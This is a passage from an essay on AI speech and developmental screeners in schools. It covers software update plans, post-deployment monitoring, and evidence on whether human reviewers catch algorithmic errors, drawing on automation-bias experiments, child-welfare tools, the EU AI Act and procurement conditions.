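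A company that makes a speech screener might say in its plan that it will retrain its recogniser each summer on new recordings of children aged four to seven, and release the new version only if sensitivity and specificity have not fallen for any of the groups listed in the plan. If the plan were approved, the company could update the software every year without a new application. It would have to apply again to estimate the likelihood of autism from the same recordings, because that is a different use. An approved plan also does not let software learn freely after release.

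The weakness of these plans is that a company can include only the changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this criticism of a European proposal to adopt them for medical devices. An update in Europe may now require a whole new assessment, and the cost leads many makers to sell models that don't change. A company could plan for new accents in its recordings, but probably not for a pandemic or a new definition of the disorder.

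A plan for monitoring software is also separate from a plan for changing it. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes 2025 FDA draft guidance saying that makers should have a plan to monitor performance after release. Few makers seem to have one. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found such plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

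Most school software doesn't go through the FDA, so a district has to get similar protection through its contract. Before an update reaches its pupils, the district could ask for the results of tests broken down by group, like those Amira Learning says it runs on each new version, and for the right to keep the old version until the end of the school year. It also needs a plan for when a check fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that hospitals be able to return to an earlier version or do without the software. To do without it, a school would need enough paper tests and enough staff who still know how to give them.

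## Whether human review corrects the software's mistakes

When software wrongly flags a child, a human reviewer is supposed to catch the mistake before it does harm. Three of the four positions rely on such a reviewer. The fourth rejects continuous monitoring altogether, so it doesn't need one.

### What a reviewer can change

In the running example, one assessment of 1,000 kindergartners produces 60 correct flags and 93 false ones. Suppose a speech-language pathologist reviews all 153 and dismisses 60% of the false flags, but also 10% of the correct ones. She upholds the flags for 54 children with the disorder and 37 without it. The positive predictive value rises from 39% to 59%, while sensitivity falls from 85% to about 77% because she dismissed the flags for six children who needed help.

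| Who decides | Correct flags left | False flags left | Predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who approves everything | 60 | 93 | 39% | 85% |
| The pathologist above | 54 | 37 | 59% | 77% |
| Reviewer who dismisses 40% at random | 36 | 56 | 39% | 51% |
| No reviewer, stricter threshold | 54 | 51 | 51% | 77% |

A reviewer has to do better than the last row, because a district can always cut false alarms without one by making the threshold stricter. If the threshold were strict enough that the software alone missed as many children as the software and the pathologist miss together, about 51 false alarms would remain, again assuming bell curves of equal width. With the pathologist, 37 remain, so her judgement improves on a stricter threshold. On these figures, a reviewer who dismisses 10% of the correct flags must dismiss more than about 45% of the false ones to do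 the same.

The pathologist spares 56 families a false alarm and misses six children with the disorder, or about nine false alarms avoided for each child missed. A district that considers a missed child nine times as bad as a false alarm therefore gains almost nothing from her work, while one that considers it three times as bad gains a lot. A shortage of evaluators strengthens the case for review. If specialists can evaluate only 60 flagged children a year, as in the earlier example, her review raises the number of those 60 who have the disorder from about 23 to about 35.

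### Why reviewers often fail

Governments have written human review into many laws without checking that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize the discretion of the official in charge, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence to support any of them. People are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often override it in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same risk score.

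Green also objects that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt bad software and to blame somebody else for the results. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If a school's software wrongly flags a child and a teacher confirms the flag, the company could likewise say that a professional made the decision.

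Experiments show that automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

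Bad advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, where accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from good advice but lost twice as much from bad advice (9.6 points). On these figures, AI that is usually right helps on balance. But a reviewer of developmental flags sees only the children the software has flagged, and in the running example 61% of those flags are wrong.

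*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a school's situation. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and were asked what mark the exercise deserved. It listed which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI had.

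When a mark was three marks too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 marks from the fair one, leaving almost half the error in place. When the mark was labelled as the AI's, that gap was 0.3 marks (22%) wider in the regression analysis and 0.2 marks wider in the raw data. The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient. The result for harsh marks is discouraging because a false flag also underrates a child. But any earlier verdict seems to pull reviewers towards it, and the AI label adds only a little to that effect.

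### The glitch in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to score most calls from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of foster care is above a set threshold, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

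For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong information into the tool, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. When the software showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

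Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, somewhat less than the 66% they investigated of all cases with that label. Many of these errors were small, and some of the families may have needed a visit anyway. But in school screening, a false flag is a score that is too high, and both these staff and the Greek teachers corrected that kind of error less well.

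People often cite a second study of the same tool as evidence that human reviewers reduce racial bias. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats that study's analysis with corrected data from the county. The tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

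The comparison is with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The gap was 7.8 points before staff had the tool, so it hardly changed after they began using it, which fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding of no significant effect on disparities. Following the score automatically would also have led to investigations of more families of both races, which accounts for part of the larger gap. Staff did protect Black families from the effects of automatic decisions, but they did not make the system much fairer than it had been before the tool.

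The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the second it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. For half the families, the teams that decide whom to investigate could see the tool's score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families. A broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

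The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of those with high scores. The tool was also not especially accurate, with an AUC of 0.76, the same as that of the Duke autism model for children 30 days old. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, the teams didn't have to search through family histories and could concentrate on what had changed. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty.

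The trial measured how a tool's score affects human decisions, but a school needs to know whether human review improves on the score alone. State law ruled out a group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate its results. Their estimates suggest that it would have done no better than the teams with the score and would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

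### What the successful reviewers could see

Separate evidence lets a reviewer notice when a score doesn't fit. Without it, she can only repeat the software's task and hope to do it better. The radiologists and the Greek teachers had only the image or exercise that the AI had supposedly judged. The Allegheny staff had heard the call, which was not part of the score, and could look up the correct records. In Colorado, the agency deliberately left the current allegation out of the tool so that staff always had information the tool didn't use.

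Reviewers' motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work they knew, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much less of it. Expertise alone isn't enough to prevent the bias, however, as the mammogram experiment showed.

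By this standard, the reviewer for the Buffalo institute's planned Screener would be in a weak position, because her only evidence would be the software's clips. Phoning the child's mother would give the reviewer the kind of separate evidence the Allegheny staff had.

### The children no reviewer sees

Every call reached the Allegheny staff, whatever its score, so they could correct scores that were too low. They investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest scores. A school reviewer who receives only flagged cases never sees the low-scoring ones, so even a good reviewer cannot correct those scores.

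About 1.2% of unflagged children in the running example have the disorder, so a random check of 100 of them would have about a 71% chance of including at least one child who has it. Finding one would remind a district that the software misses children, but the check would usually find only one or two of the ten missed.

Teachers and parents will find more of the software's mistakes if the school still listens to their concerns. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as confirming a false flag, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because no alert appeared. A teacher worried about a child might drop the matter because the software has scored the child every week without flagging a problem. Schools should therefore look more closely at a child whenever an adult is concerned, whatever the software's score.

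### Conditions for meaningful review

The simplest improvement is to have the reviewer judge the child before seeing the score. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work, and the AI's misleading advice treated her silence as a lack of engagement.

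When the advice was misleading, trainees who had first recorded their own view had 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had not. If 40% would otherwise have answered correctly, recording a view first would raise that to about 56%. When the advice was good, judging first made no significant difference, but the result is compatible with a moderate drop in correct answers. The participants were students working through written scenarios, so the effect on experienced pathologists could be smaller.

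This method has a problem in screening if a pathologist reviews only flagged children, because she knows the software's result before she plays the recording. The school would have to include unflagged children without telling her which ones were flagged. Adding 100 unflagged children to the 153 flagged ones would increase her work by about two-thirds, but it would also give the school a chance of finding children the software missed.

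The evidence for direct contact is stronger and comes from developmental screening itself. As described earlier, a follow-up interview with parents removed most of an autism questionnaire's false alarms without losing any of the autistic children the questionnaire had correctly flagged. Emovon and colleagues watched eight clinicians at 17 toddler check-ups. When reviewing a worrying result, the clinicians looked at whether the child made eye contact, smiled and babbled, and went back over the parent's answers. The clinicians complained that parents sometimes misunderstood the questions.

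Those clinicians also said that discussing a result took longer than a check-up allowed. Without enough time, reviewers can't properly check the software's results. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, which allows less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. A speech-language pathologist could likewise focus on children whose scores fall near the threshold or whose accents the software handles badly.

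Reviewers also need the authority to dismiss a flag, and dismissing it should take no more effort than confirming it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Reviewers will confirm more flags if they can do so with one click but must write a reason to dismiss one. They will also confirm more if their school blames teachers for dismissing a flag on a child who later receives a diagnosis, but never for confirming a false one.

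A reviewer with the authority to overrule the software can still be wrong. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were correct only 29.4% of the time. The figure is weak evidence of their general ability, because people tend to disagree with AI on the harder questions. But it is a good reason to check the cases where reviewers dismiss the software's concerns as well as the cases where they confirm them.

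Schools could test reviewers by adding recordings of children whom specialists have already evaluated to the cases they review. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. Twenty test cases with false flags would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who dismisses 60% of false flags from one who dismisses 10%, though the estimate for any one reviewer could be off by about 20 percentage points. There is still no evidence that this improves the review of developmental flags, and families would have to agree to this use of the recordings.

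Publishing how often reviewers dismiss flags would expose a school where they never do. European and British regulators have suggested that if people almost always agree with a system, its decisions count as automated. But the dismissal rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers dismiss the right flags. In the table, the careful pathologist and the reviewer who chooses at random both dismiss about 40% of flags. A district should therefore publish the rate together with the results of full evaluations of some of the children whose flags were dismissed.

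Telling reviewers about likely mistakes helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that people were less influenced by a biased AI when they read about its risk of error than when they read about its accuracy. So a pathologist should hear that six in ten flags are false, rather than that the tool is "90% accurate". The clinicians in Emovon and colleagues' study wanted explanations of each prediction, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Letting the reviewer hear the recording is safer, because she can check the software's transcript against it.

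### How families can appeal

Parents will catch some mistakes that reviewers miss. A parent who disputes a flag should be able to have a trained person test the child again, ideally one who hasn't seen the first result. The parent of an unflagged child also needs a way to request testing. Under American special-education law, any parent can ask for a full evaluation. A school that refuses must explain why in writing, and the parent can challenge the refusal through mediation or a hearing.

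Appeals are a poor substitute for good review beforehand. As Green points out, they leave the person harmed by a mistake to get it corrected, and that person may not know that an appeal is possible and may wait a long time for the result. Appeals will also favour parents with time, confidence and good English. A district could reduce this bias by including an appeal form and a telephone number with every notice of a flag, all in the family's own language.

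### Alert fatigue and the cost to teachers

People who receive too many false alerts may stop checking them properly, a problem called alert fatigue. It leads to the opposite mistake from automation bias, because the reviewer dismisses every alert instead of approving it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

How often a district flags children can therefore determine which mistake its reviewers make. Under the earlier rule of one positive result in nine, a reviewer who dismissed all 640 flags without looking would be right 89% of the time but would miss all 70 children with the disorder. Under the three-positive rule, most flags are correct, so each one is worth a reviewer's attention.

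The rule also determines how much time review takes. At ten minutes a flag, 640 flags would take 107 hours a year, compared with 20 hours for the 119 flags under the three-positive rule. If the reviewer spends half an hour meeting each child instead, the totals are 320 and 60 hours. Time spent on false flags leaves pathologists less time for therapy.

Classroom teachers shouldn't have to decide alone whether a flag is right, though schools may be tempted to give them the work. Most teachers have no training in diagnosing a language disorder, but they can usefully report whether a child talks at playtime. They can at least recognise a bad mark from AI, because they mark work themselves. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that teachers liked the speed of AI marking but still reviewed the marks and answered pupils who were confused by them.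 One said that if the feedback didn't match what the class had been taught to expect, "I have to re-do it anyway."

Relying on the software may also make reviewers worse over time. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some received advice from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample, and they kept making the same mistake after the AI was gone. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether the Allegheny staff did well partly because they had learned the job without a score. Speech-language pathologists who review flags should keep assessing some children without the software.

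### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which would include many tools that assess children, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a school, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

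These rules cover authority well and information fairly well. But they set no minimum time for each case, do not require the reviewer to meet the child, and do not require anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system. A European school could therefore comply with Article 14 once it applies in December 2027 and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

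### What a contract could add

American schools have no equivalent federal rule, but states and districts can set conditions when they buy software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) recommends statewide purchasing rules, impact assessments for high-risk tools and continued monitoring after purchase. It also wants states to help districts that lack the staff to check a company's claims or negotiate a contract. For a developmental screener, the contract could require the company to:

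- hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her own view;
- let her hear the recording, and dismiss a flag as easily as she confirms it;
- accept test cases and unflagged children in the review queue;
- record how long each review took and what the reviewer decided;
- give the district those records, broken down by language and other groups.

Green would go further and require public bodies to publish evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. No developmental screener described so far appears to meet this demanding standard. But it is reasonable to ask a company that advertises human review as a safeguard to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

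### An experiment for schools

A district could produce that evidence by comparing two kinds of review. In the basic review, a pathologist sees the flag and the clips the software selected. In the fuller review, another pathologist reviews a mix of flagged and unflagged children, records her view of each child before seeing any score, and spends half an hour with the child and on the phone to a parent. Both pathologists would review every flagged child without knowing the other's decision.

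Specialists who had seen neither the score nor the reviews would then fully evaluate every flagged child, including those both reviewers had dismissed. They would also evaluate any unflagged child a reviewer was worried about. No child would lose help because of the experiment, and the researchers would learn which dismissals were right.

Wrong dismissals are harder to measure than correct ones because there are fewer of them. Researchers would need about 200 correct flags to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong dismissals from 20% to 10% of those flags. To get that many with the example tool, they would have to screen about 3,400 kindergartners and fully evaluate about 510. More than 300 of those 510 would be false flags, enough to detect a rise in correct dismissals from 40% to 60%. The study would also need several dozen pathologists, because a result from three or four might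 reflect only their own skill.

The researchers could use the same evaluations to work out how many false alarms would have remained under a stricter threshold that missed the same number of children. If neither kind of review left fewer false alarms than that, the district should tighten the threshold and let its pathologists spend the review time evaluating and treating children.
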